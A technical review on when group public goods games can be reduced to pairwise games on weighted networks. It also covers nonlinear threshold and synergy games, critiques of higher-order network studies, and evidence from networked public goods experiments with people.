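With g = 3 and R = 1.8, the partner gets 0.6 and the cooperator pays 0.2. Two cooperators therefore earn 0.4 each from their pair. A cooperator paired with a defector loses 0.2 while the defector earns 0.6, and two defectors earn nothing. Each member of the group plays two such games:

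| Cooperators among the other two | Cooperator: pot | Cooperator: two pairs | Defector: pot | Defector: two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

In *Structure coefficients and strategy selection in multiplayer games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) credit the split to Hauert and Szabó's 2003 paper and write it in a form that also covers players who contribute different amounts.

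Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, derive an equivalent pair game and remark that it is not a two-player public goods game. That is true if each contribution must be one unit, but a two-player public goods game with contributions of 0.8 and a multiplication factor of 1.5 gives exactly the pair payoffs above. A modeller who keeps R at 1.8 and has cooperators contribute a full unit on every link, as in the earlier guess of one game per link, gets the wrong pair game.

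### Overlapping groups and weighted links

When groups overlap, the payments between two players add up. If player j cooperates, player i receives

w = the sum of R/g over all the groups that i and j share.

We can therefore calculate the payoffs from a graph that links every two people who share a group, with weight w on each link. In the earlier four-person example, with groups ABC and CD and R = 1.8, the links AB, AC and BC have weight 0.6 and CD has weight 0.9. Calculating from this graph produces the real payoffs for all four people. An ordinary projection has the same four links without the weights.

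The graph also needs each player's own cost of cooperating, which is the sum of 1 − R/g over that player's groups. The weights between players do not always determine it. Suppose four people meet twice as a group of four, or instead meet once in each of the six possible pairs. Every link has weight R/2 either way. At R = 1.5, however, cooperating costs a player 1.25 in the two large groups and 0.75 in the three pairs. A link from each player to itself, weighted by the sum of R/g over the player's groups, supplies the missing information, because all the weights at a player then add up to R times the number of memberships. (With a fixed cost per player, the links need a direction too, since a cooperator with many groups gives less to each.)

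Physicists' studies of lattices and scale-free networks, and the 2021 hypergraph model, all used linear payoffs. Pairwise interactions can produce such payoffs, so any differences between group models and ordinary graphs in those studies must have come from who affects whom, how strongly, and who copies whom.

The split also explains a formula that Guo and colleagues reached by a longer route. Suppose cooperation is favoured in a two-person game when the benefit to the partner exceeds B times the cost. In the pair game above, benefit divided by cost is r(g − 1)/(1 − r), so the condition becomes

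r > B/(g − 1 + B).

With three memberships in groups of four, a player has nine co-players. Under the death-birth rule and weak selection, B is then 9, which gives r = 0.75, or R = 3. Guo and colleagues compare thresholds of this kind and conclude that group interactions make it easier for cooperation to emerge, but the thresholds of 3 and 9 are the same condition in different units. At R = 3, the pot gives each partner 0.75 at a cost of 0.083 per partner, a ratio of 9.

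### The claim that pairs cannot produce linear payoffs

Perc and colleagues introduce the public goods game with three microbes, some of which release a useful chemical. Each microbe's benefit is R times the share of producers, and producing reduces a microbe's payoff by 1. This is the linear game with g = 3, so the pairwise interactions in the table above generate its payoffs. The paper's claim that these payoffs "cannot be generated by means of pairwise interactions" is therefore wrong as it stands.

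The claim could hold on a narrower reading, in which each pair must play a public goods game with the same R as the group. Then no size of contribution makes the pair payoffs add up to the group payoffs unless R = 1. The claim is also correct for some other benefit functions. On the same page, Perc and colleagues use one in which the full benefit appears as soon as anyone produces it. With three players, no set of pair games gives those payoffs.

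The claim would also hold for some networks if only certain pairs could play. McAvoy and Hauert consider a group on the square lattice with a central player and four neighbours who have no links to one another. The neighbours benefit from one another's contributions, so two-person games along the four links cannot reproduce their payoffs. Three-person games, each with the centre and two neighbours, can supply the missing payoffs. Each neighbour then receives the centre's contribution three times, so a two-person game with the centre has to subtract two of them. The linear game on this lattice therefore needs three-person games if interactions must follow the drawn links, but two-person games are enough if the modeller may add the effective links described earlier.

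Perc and colleagues also suggest that experimenters might learn whether pair or group interactions govern a colony by measuring its benefits and costs. A nonlinear benefit function could rule out pair interactions, but a linear one would fit either.

### Rules that still need the group

Splitting a group's payoffs into pairwise payoffs does not make the copying rule pairwise. In the 2021 hypergraph model, a player picks one of its groups and compares itself with the best earner there. Take the four people who meet either twice as a group of four or once in each pair, and suppose that A earns more than C and D. When B updates, it compares itself with A every time if the four meet as a group, but only one time in three if they meet in pairs. The links and their weights are the same in both cases.

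Pérez-Reche (2026) notes in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* that a rule on an ordinary graph can depend on the joint state of all of a node's neighbours. Such a rule involves more than pairs even though the graph has no hyperedges. By that standard, copy-the-best and death-birth updating are group processes even when every game has two players. A fair comparison of pair and group payoffs must therefore use the same copying rule for both.

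Conditional cooperators also require a group model, because a single defector changes how much several of them contribute. Their payoffs are not a sum of payoffs from two-person games, even though the return from the pot is linear in total contributions.

### When one contributor is not enough

Suppose three neighbours share a broken pump that takes at least two people to repair. Helping costs 1, and a working pump is worth 3 to each neighbour, whether or not they helped.

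| Cooperators among the other two | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

No sum of two-person games gives these payoffs. Suppose A defects, and her payoff is the sum of what she earns in a game with B and a game with C. She earns 0 when B and C both defect and 0 when only B cooperates, so B's cooperation adds nothing to her payoff. The same is true of C's. Her payoff would therefore be 0 when both cooperate, but she earns 3. The argument holds even if she plays a different game with each neighbour.

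When a group game is a sum of two-player games, each additional cooperating co-player changes a player's payoff by the same amount. McAvoy and Hauert prove that a game with two strategies, in which only the number of cooperators matters, splits into pairs if and only if the payoffs of cooperators and of defectors are each linear in that number. Some nonlinear games still split into games with fewer players than the whole group. If the benefit grows with the square of the number of contributors, for example, games of at most three players are enough, however large the group is.

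Other games cannot be split into two-person games at all. In a *weakest-link* game, everyone's benefit depends on the smallest contribution, as when neighbours each build a section of a dike. In a *best-shot* game, it depends on the largest, as when several laboratories look for the same cure. *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* (2016) calls the threshold game, such as the pump example, the simplest truly multiplayer game. The paper did not find the marked rise in cooperation on uneven networks that others had found for two-person games.

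The pump game can also end in two different ways. Cooperating gains a player 2 if exactly one of the other two cooperates, and loses 1 otherwise. In a well-mixed population where a share x cooperates, the average gain is

6x(1 − x) − 1,

which is positive when x is between 21% and 79%. A population that starts below 21% loses all its cooperators, while one that starts above 21% settles at 79%. Such a population is *bistable*, meaning that it has two stable outcomes and the starting point decides between them.

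In the linear game, the gain from cooperating is the same at every x, so there is no such critical mass. In other two-person games, the average gain is a straight line in x, which crosses zero at most once. A two-person game can therefore have a critical mass, below which the population moves to full defection and above which it moves to full cooperation. The pump game makes both full defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors stable, which no two-person game can do in a well-mixed population that follows the replicator equation.

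### Synergy and diminishing returns

Llabrés and colleagues use a benefit function that bends gradually. If n members cooperate, the pot is worth

R(1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(n−1)),

so each further contribution adds δ times as much as the one before. At δ = 1 this is the linear game. Contributions reinforce one another when δ is above 1 and have diminishing returns when it is below 1. In a well-mixed population, the average gain from cooperating is

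r[1 + (δ − 1)x]^(g−1) − 1.

A few cooperators can spread among defectors if r is above 1. Full cooperation is stable if r is above 1/δ^(g−1). In groups of three with δ = 1.5, the threshold for stable full cooperation is 0.44, so the population is bistable for r between 0.44 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the threshold is 4, and cooperators and defectors coexist for r between 1 and 4.

Two-person games can imitate much of this. We can draw a straight line between the gain at x = 0 and the gain at x = 1, and choose the two-person game that has this line as its gain. That game reproduces both boundaries exactly and gets only the critical mass wrong:

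| Group size | δ | r | Critical mass in the group game | Critical mass in the two-person game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 54% | 53% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 58% | 53% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 27% | 16% |

None of these three group games can be split into two-person games, but a pairwise model of the one with δ = 1.1 would be good enough for most purposes. McAvoy and Hauert give a more extreme example, a linear game in which every member also gets a bonus if everyone contributes. Any bonus, however small, makes it impossible to split the game into smaller games.

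Pairwise models do worse when group sizes are mixed. Llabrés and colleagues combine pairs that have diminishing returns with groups of three that have synergy. Suppose a quarter of each player's games have three players, δ is 0.5 in the pairs and 1.8 in the groups of three, and R is 2.22. By their equation, a population that starts below 84% cooperation settles at 18%, while one that starts above that reaches full cooperation. As in the pump game, a mixture and a uniform population are both stable, which can't happen with pairs alone under random mixing. But with these values of δ, it happens only for R between about 2.19 and 2.25. Llabrés and colleagues also cite a similar result for groups of one size, some with synergy and others with diminishing returns, so mixed sizes are not essential.

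They also simulated the game on hypergraphs of 2,400 players, each in an average of six pairs and two groups of three. When every player was in the same number of pairs and groups of three, the results stayed close to those for a well-mixed population, which they attribute to the Fermi rule. Cooperation began at a lower R on scale-free hypergraphs. It spread most easily there when the first cooperators were hubs and the same players were hubs in both the pairs and the groups of three. Players compared total payoffs, so hubs could again attract imitators by playing more games.

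Under the death-birth rule and weak selection, by contrast, structure matters even when everyone has the same number of memberships. The formula of Sheng and colleagues for groups of three gives these critical values of R:

| Memberships per player | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.22 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| Very many | 4.24 | 3.00 | 2.18 |

These values mark the point at which a single cooperator becomes more likely to take over the population than it would by chance. Other papers use the point at which it becomes more likely to take over than a single defector. The two tests give the same threshold in the linear game, but Sheng and colleagues show that they differ in nonlinear games, where critical factors from one test can't be compared with those from the other.

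### Abrupt transitions to cooperation

Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) report the best-known result for nonlinear group games in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*. They mixed two-player and three-player games and raised the share of three-player games. At a critical share, it suddenly became possible for most players to cooperate, though full defection also remained possible. They call this transition explosive and present it as a new explanation for how cooperation survives.

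Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, build on this model and give payoffs that show where the jump comes from. Cooperating costs a player 0.1 in every two-player game. It also costs 0.1 in a three-player game if the two co-players behave alike. If one of them cooperates and the other defects, cooperating gains a/2. When a share θ of a player's games have three players, the average gain in a well-mixed population is

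θ(a + 0.2)x(1 − x) − 0.1.

At a = 0.4, the gain is largest at x = 50%, where it equals 0.15θ − 0.1. This becomes positive when θ passes two-thirds, and at that point a state with half the population cooperating suddenly appears. When all games have three players, the critical mass is 21% cooperators and the stable mixture has 79%, as in the pump game.

The same formula shows that a true group game does not always lead to a new outcome. At a = −0.2, a player's payoff in a three-player game is exactly the average of the payoffs from two pair games, so the game can be split into pair games. For a between −0.2 and 0.2, it cannot be split this way, but cooperation still dies out under random mixing, however many three-player games there are.

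Bistability also appears in this model without any groups of three. Chen and colleagues let a game fall into a poor state when it has fewer than two cooperators, and in that state a cooperator's contribution is worth less to the others. If the loss is 0.2, the gain from cooperating in a population that plays only in pairs is 0.2x − 0.1, so the critical mass is 50%. In their simulations with this loss and a = 0.2 or 0.4, the population was bistable at every mixture, from pairs only to groups of three only.

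In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) let players cooperate in pairs and defect in groups of three, or the reverse. Each of the 1,500 players belonged to four pairs and two groups of three. A player could copy a neighbour's behaviour in groups and adopt it in pairs, and the team varied how often two members of a group of three also met as a pair. They report that such nested interactions can raise cooperation above the level possible when players use one strategy everywhere.

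To make the games comparable, Sadekar and colleagues doubled the pair payoffs for the three-player game, so a player earns the same as in two pair games when both co-players cooperate or both defect. But when one cooperates and the other defects, a defector earns 0.7 instead of the 1.1 it would earn from two pair games. Because Sadekar and colleagues kept the 0.7 fixed and varied only a cooperator's payoff in this case, none of their three-player games is a sum of pair games. Such a game would have been the natural control.

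### Testing a group game against pairs

Pérez-Reche's review objects to drawing conclusions about groups from such results. It discusses the study by Civilini and colleagues and a 2021 paper by H. Guo and colleagues on simplicial complexes. Guo and colleagues found that populations shifted from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating as group interactions became more common, and that the two strategies coexisted along the way. According to Pérez-Reche, they state that no pairwise game on any network could reproduce this coexistence, but they compared it with only one pairwise model. Spatial structure is known to support coexistence in two-person games too.

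Pérez-Reche calls the explosive transition "non-diagnostic" because many nonlinear systems jump abruptly between two stable states without any group interactions, as the populations of pairs in Chen and colleagues' model do. The objection is weaker when a mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable and full defection is stable too, because pair games with fixed payoffs cannot produce that combination under random mixing. Even that combination would not rule out pair games on a structured network.

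*Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) takes the criticism further by showing that group and pairwise games have the same critical behaviour. It also shows that the explosive transition fits the theory of directed percolation, the standard description of how an activity that cannot restart by itself, such as an epidemic, dies out. But critical behaviour concerns how cooperation vanishes close to a transition, and two models can share it even if their transitions occur at very different values of R. Predicting whether a particular fishing crew will cooperate at R = 2 may still require a group model.

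Pérez-Reche proposes that any claim about replacing a group model with a pairwise one should specify which models are candidates, what they must reproduce, and how closely.

In the pump game, whether pairwise links are enough depends on what can be a node and what the model must reproduce. If the pump can be a node that records how many people have helped, each person interacts only with the pump, and pairwise links are enough. A bipartite graph of players and groups allows this. If only players can be nodes, pairwise links can't reproduce the payoffs, but they can still reproduce who earns more inside a mixed group. Chalub and Souza note that payoffs in groups whose members all behave alike don't affect this comparison and can be changed freely. If each player gets 5 in a group of three cooperators and −3 in a group of three defectors, the pump payoffs lie on straight lines and can be split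 into pairwise payoffs.

A convincing test of pairwise models for a nonlinear public goods game would run the group game on the real groups and two-person games on their weighted projection, with the same copying rule and the same starting shares of cooperators. The modeller would search all two-person payoffs for the best match, since a poor match from one arbitrary pair game proves little. The modeller would fit the payoffs on some starting shares, then check whether the pair game reproduces the final level of cooperation and the critical mass on others, within a margin of error set in advance. Running the linear game on the same groups would separate the effect of nonlinear payoffs from the effect of who belongs to which group. In the model of Chen and colleagues, when payoffs do not respond to behaviour and a = −0.2, the group game and the matching pair game must give the same result,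 so any difference would point to an error in the comparison.

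## Experiments with people in networked public goods games

All the critical factors so far come from simulated players. Experiments show what people do on a network, but most vary the links and do not show whether the groups matter.

### Five networks of 24 people

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first built a panel of 152 workers who had already played a smaller version of the game. The first 24 of them to log in, read the instructions and pass a quiz then played for ten rounds. Each round, a player received 10 points and had up to 45 seconds to decide how many to contribute.

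Each player had five neighbours and earned 0.4 points for each point that they or a neighbour contributed. In this report's notation, that is a group of six with r = 0.4 and R = 2.4. After each round, players saw their own total earnings and each neighbour's contribution, but not their neighbours' earnings.

The five networks differed in how many of a player's neighbours were linked to one another:

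| Network | Pairs of neighbours who are linked | Average distance between players | Games with people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 100% | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two separate sets of twelve | 80% | 1.81 | 3 |
| A ring of four tightly linked groups | 60% | 2.54 | 8 |
| The same ring with some links swapped at random | 41% | 2.23 | 4 |
| Random links | 9% | 2.01 | 4 |

Average contributions fell over the ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks. Suri and Watts tested each round separately and found no significant difference between the networks in any round. The smallest P-value was 0.17, in round 8.

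With so few games per network, however, tests could easily miss a moderate difference. When comparing the averages of two sets of four games, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 2.4 times the standard deviation between games. Contributions also varied considerably between games on the same network. Suri and Watts ran eight games on the ring because two had unusually high contributions.

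In 2007, Cassar reported less cooperation on small-world networks than on regular or random ones, in a prisoner's dilemma with 18 people and 80 rounds. Suri and Watts argue that the network did not cause the difference, because it was already there in the first 20 rounds. But people can react to their neighbours well before round 20, and Suri and Watts's own games lasted only ten rounds.

### Groups of six or bundles of pairs?

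The experiment defines groups by links, as the models do, but each player earns income only from the group centred on that player, as in Szabó and Hauert's shortcut on the lattice. Players therefore earn nothing from people they have no link to.

The game therefore splits into two-person games along the drawn links. Each contributed point gives 0.4 to each of five neighbours and costs the contributor 0.6, or 0.12 per link. The experiment tests whether links among a player's neighbours matter, but it can't test whether it matters who shares a pot.

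The null result is also weak evidence against network reciprocity. In the large networks of the theory, under the death-birth rule, the benefit to a neighbour divided by the cost has to exceed the number of neighbours, which is five here. The actual ratio is 0.4/0.12, or 3.3. In a small network where all positions look alike, with N players who have d neighbours each, the ratio has to exceed

(N − 2)/(N/d − 2),

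which is 7.9 for 24 players with five neighbours. The theory would not have predicted much cooperation on these networks in the first place. Players also had no way to copy high earners in general, because they did not see what their neighbours earned.

Other experiments more openly use the name "public goods game" for a set of two-person games. In *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025), six people play seven rounds, and a cooperator pays 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. Players can also change the network by forming and cutting links.

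### How far generosity spreads

In 30 further games, computers filled four of the 24 places and contributed either all 10 points or nothing in every round. Suri and Watts placed them so that nearly every person had exactly one computer as a neighbour, and did not tell people that computers were playing. Computers that contributed all 10 points raised people's contributions on all five networks, and those that contributed nothing lowered them.

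The effect was not consistently larger where neighbours were linked to one another. Such links made people's contributions more alike, but a tightly linked group can pull contributions down as well as keep them up.

Suri and Watts ran another 20 games to test whether generosity spreads further. They put the four generous computer players into two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two of these players as neighbours and others were two steps away from them. People two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in games without computer players. People with two generous computer neighbours contributed more than people with none, but less than people with only one, perhaps because people free ride when their neighbours are so generous.

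These results rule out a strong cascade, but a weak one would be hard to detect. In the games where each person had one computer neighbour, the 20 people together contributed between 0.8 and 1.4 extra points for every extra point from the generous computers. With five people to each computer, that is about 0.2 points per person. If the response spread at the same rate, somebody two steps away would add 0.04 points for each neighbour in between. A computer giving 5 points more than a person would have given would then add 0.2 points at that distance, out of a possible 10.

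In 2010, Fowler and Christakis claimed that generosity spreads up to three steps. They used data from an experiment that reshuffled its groups every round, so a "step" partly connected a person with their own earlier behaviour. Suri and Watts kept the neighbours fixed, so their experiment is the better test of whether generosity spreads along network links.

The stakes were low, about $1.50 per person per game, although halving the pay per point in a preliminary test made little difference. Contributions in preliminary games with groups of four closely matched those in an earlier laboratory study. The small number of people and rounds is a more serious limit. No two players in the random network were more than three steps apart, and ten rounds leave little time for clusters of cooperators to form and grow.

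### Belonging to two groups at once

An older laboratory experiment comes closer to the hypergraph models. Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter (2003), in *Living in Two Neighborhoods*, arranged nine people in a three-by-three grid:

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Every row and every column was a group of three with its own pot, so player 4 shared one pot with 5 and 6 and another with 1 and 7. In each group, a player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, with R = 1.8 and r = 0.6. The groups stayed the same for all 20 rounds. Players made both decisions on one screen, which also showed the average contribution in each group and the player's own income from it.

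The 126 participants, in 14 grids, tended to give more to whichever group had given more in the previous round. Events in one group had very little effect on what a player gave to the other. About 10% of players did not distinguish between their groups. Another 48 people each played in only one group of three, and their contributions followed almost the same pattern, so belonging to a second group did not noticeably change how much people gave.

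The people in this experiment mostly made separate decisions in each group, whereas most models give each player one strategy for all groups. In those models, cooperation spreads from one group to another because players use the same strategy everywhere. Sadekar and colleagues' model lets players behave differently in pairs and in groups of three, but not in two groups of the same size.

Separate budgets may have made it easier to treat the groups separately. In *Inequality, role reversal and cooperation in multiple group membership settings*, players divide a single endowment between local pots, each of which benefits three people, and a global pot that benefits all six, so a contribution to one pot leaves less for the others. In *The Effects of Global and Local Heterogeneity on Cooperation*, Bjedov, Lapointe and colleagues (2025) also let people contribute to local and global goods at the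 same time. They recruited French and German speakers in a bilingual part of Switzerland and found that mixing speakers of the two languages reduced cooperation. Both designs concern who the members are and what they have to gain, but neither tests whether a graph could substitute for the groups.

### Do people copy high earners?

Early experiments provided little support for imitation. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reported a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice in which more than 70% of choices matched those of the best-earning neighbour, but many matches occur by chance when there are only two options. The researchers also simulated players who copied their best-earning neighbour, using a 13-by-13 lattice and the same payoffs. Cooperation in the simulations always ended at zero or close to 100%, never at the intermediate level that people had shown.

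In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the behaviour of 400 people who either kept the same neighbours or got new ones after every round. A later review called the evidence for imitation in that experiment borderline.

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) contains that review and also reports a more direct test, in which 144 people played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds on four-by-four lattices. All of them saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings.

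Cooperation started at about 50% and fell to about 30% within ten rounds, both when earnings were visible and when they were hidden. But earnings did affect who switched strategy. According to the fitted model, a player who earned as much as the neighbours had a 29% chance of switching in the next round in both versions. If the neighbours earned 10 points more, the chance was 35% with hidden earnings and 44% with visible ones. This difference of 9 percentage points is the best estimate here of how much people respond to seeing that others earn more.

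Even that estimate is less certain than it looks, because Grujić and Lenaerts treated every decision as a separate data point, although the 16 people on a lattice influence one another and there were only nine lattices. They also note that players may have reacted emotionally to earning less, without deliberately copying anyone.

The experiment has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and four neighbours per player, so it satisfies the theory's condition for large networks. Grujić and Lenaerts had therefore expected 45–60% cooperation. But the formula for small networks requires a ratio above 7 on a 16-node lattice, so low cooperation is less surprising than they suggest.

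### Responding to contributions, or learning from one's own earnings

Suri and Watts used computer players in their experiment to show that people respond to what others contribute. People may also learn from their own earnings, without copying anybody. Most experiments show participants both contributions and earnings, which makes it hard to tell whether they are responding to others' contributions or learning from their own earnings.

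Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated them. They put 616 people into isolated groups of four with r = 0.4, the same return as in Suri and Watts's networks, and varied what players saw after each of nine rounds:

- Players who saw only their own earnings cut their contributions from 49% of the endowment to 18%.
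- Players who saw only what their groupmates had contributed went from 47% to 29%.

Other groups saw both contributions and earnings. Their contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster than those of players who saw only contributions, although anyone who knew the contributions could have calculated the earnings. Many players evidently had not understood the payoffs. Before the main game, 82% contributed something even when their groupmates were computers and the money helped nobody. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* also reports that people learn from their own payoffs when grouped with computers that play at random.

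Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that conditional cooperation has little to do with the decline in contributions. That seems right for the average decline, but people may still respond to one another. A player who matches the others' contributions need not give less over time if the others hold steady. The games with computer players and the two-group experiment test such responses better, and people responded in both. Their motive remains unclear, since they would respond in the same way if they wrongly believed that the most profitable contribution depends on what others give.

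For a model of groups, it matters whose earnings people can see, because copying the best earner within a single group spreads defection. In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, the median contribution ended below 15% of the endowment in every treatment that gave players information, and at zero in five of the eight treatments that tested social learning.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found in simulations that imitation can help cooperation only if players also see what their co-players earn in other groups. Falk and colleagues' participants belonged to two groups but did not see their groupmates' earnings elsewhere, so these experiments do not test the kind of imitation that supports cooperation in the models. Until an experiment does, a rule that combines responses to each group's contributions with learning from one's own earnings has better experimental support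 than copy-the-best.

### An experiment with the same links and different groups

No published experiment appears to have rearranged the groups while keeping the links and the overall incentives the same. Nested designs come close. Adding two local pots inside a group of six leaves the same 15 pairs linked, but gives people new ways to contribute and changes how much each pair can gain from cooperating. *Higher-order interactions shape collective human behaviour*, a recent overview of the field, draws on data from scientific collaborations and contact networks.

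A registered trial, *Cooperation in a Public Goods Game Across Network Structures*, is planned with 66 networks of three kinds, far more than Suri and Watts had. However, it varies the network structure, and it pays each participant the square root of a donation. If each donation is converted separately, the benefits from different donors add up, and the game still splits into pairs.

Falk and colleagues' grid would suit the missing experiment. If we link everyone who shares a row or column, the nine players have 18 links. Those links could define six groups of three, nine neighbourhood groups of five, or 18 pairs. Suppose each player makes a single choice, to contribute to all their pots or to none. The contributions and multiplication factors below then make a contributor 0.8 worse off in every version, while the other eight players gain 2.4 between them:

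| Groups | Pots per player | Paid into each pot | R | Gain to each linked player | Gain to each unlinked player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rows and columns | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Nine neighbourhood groups | 5 | 0.28 | 2.14 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 18 pairs | 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The rows-and-columns version gives the same payoffs as the pairs version, whatever players do. If people behaved differently in the two, the reason would have to be how they think about a shared pot. In the neighbourhood version, 40% of the benefit to others goes to people the contributor has no link to. Comparing this version with the rows-and-columns version would show whether the modeller's usual guess about groups changes what people do.

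Players should see the same things in all three versions, such as the choices of the four people they are linked to. The experimenters could then show players in half of the grids what those four people earned in total, which would test the effect of imitation separately from the effect of the groups. Another version could make each pot in a row or column pay out only if at least two members contribute, a rule that no set of two-person games can reproduce.

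People in the same grid influence one another, so each grid counts as one observation. The experiment would need about 17 grids (153 people) per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two versions. Detecting half that difference would take about 64 grids (576 people) per version.
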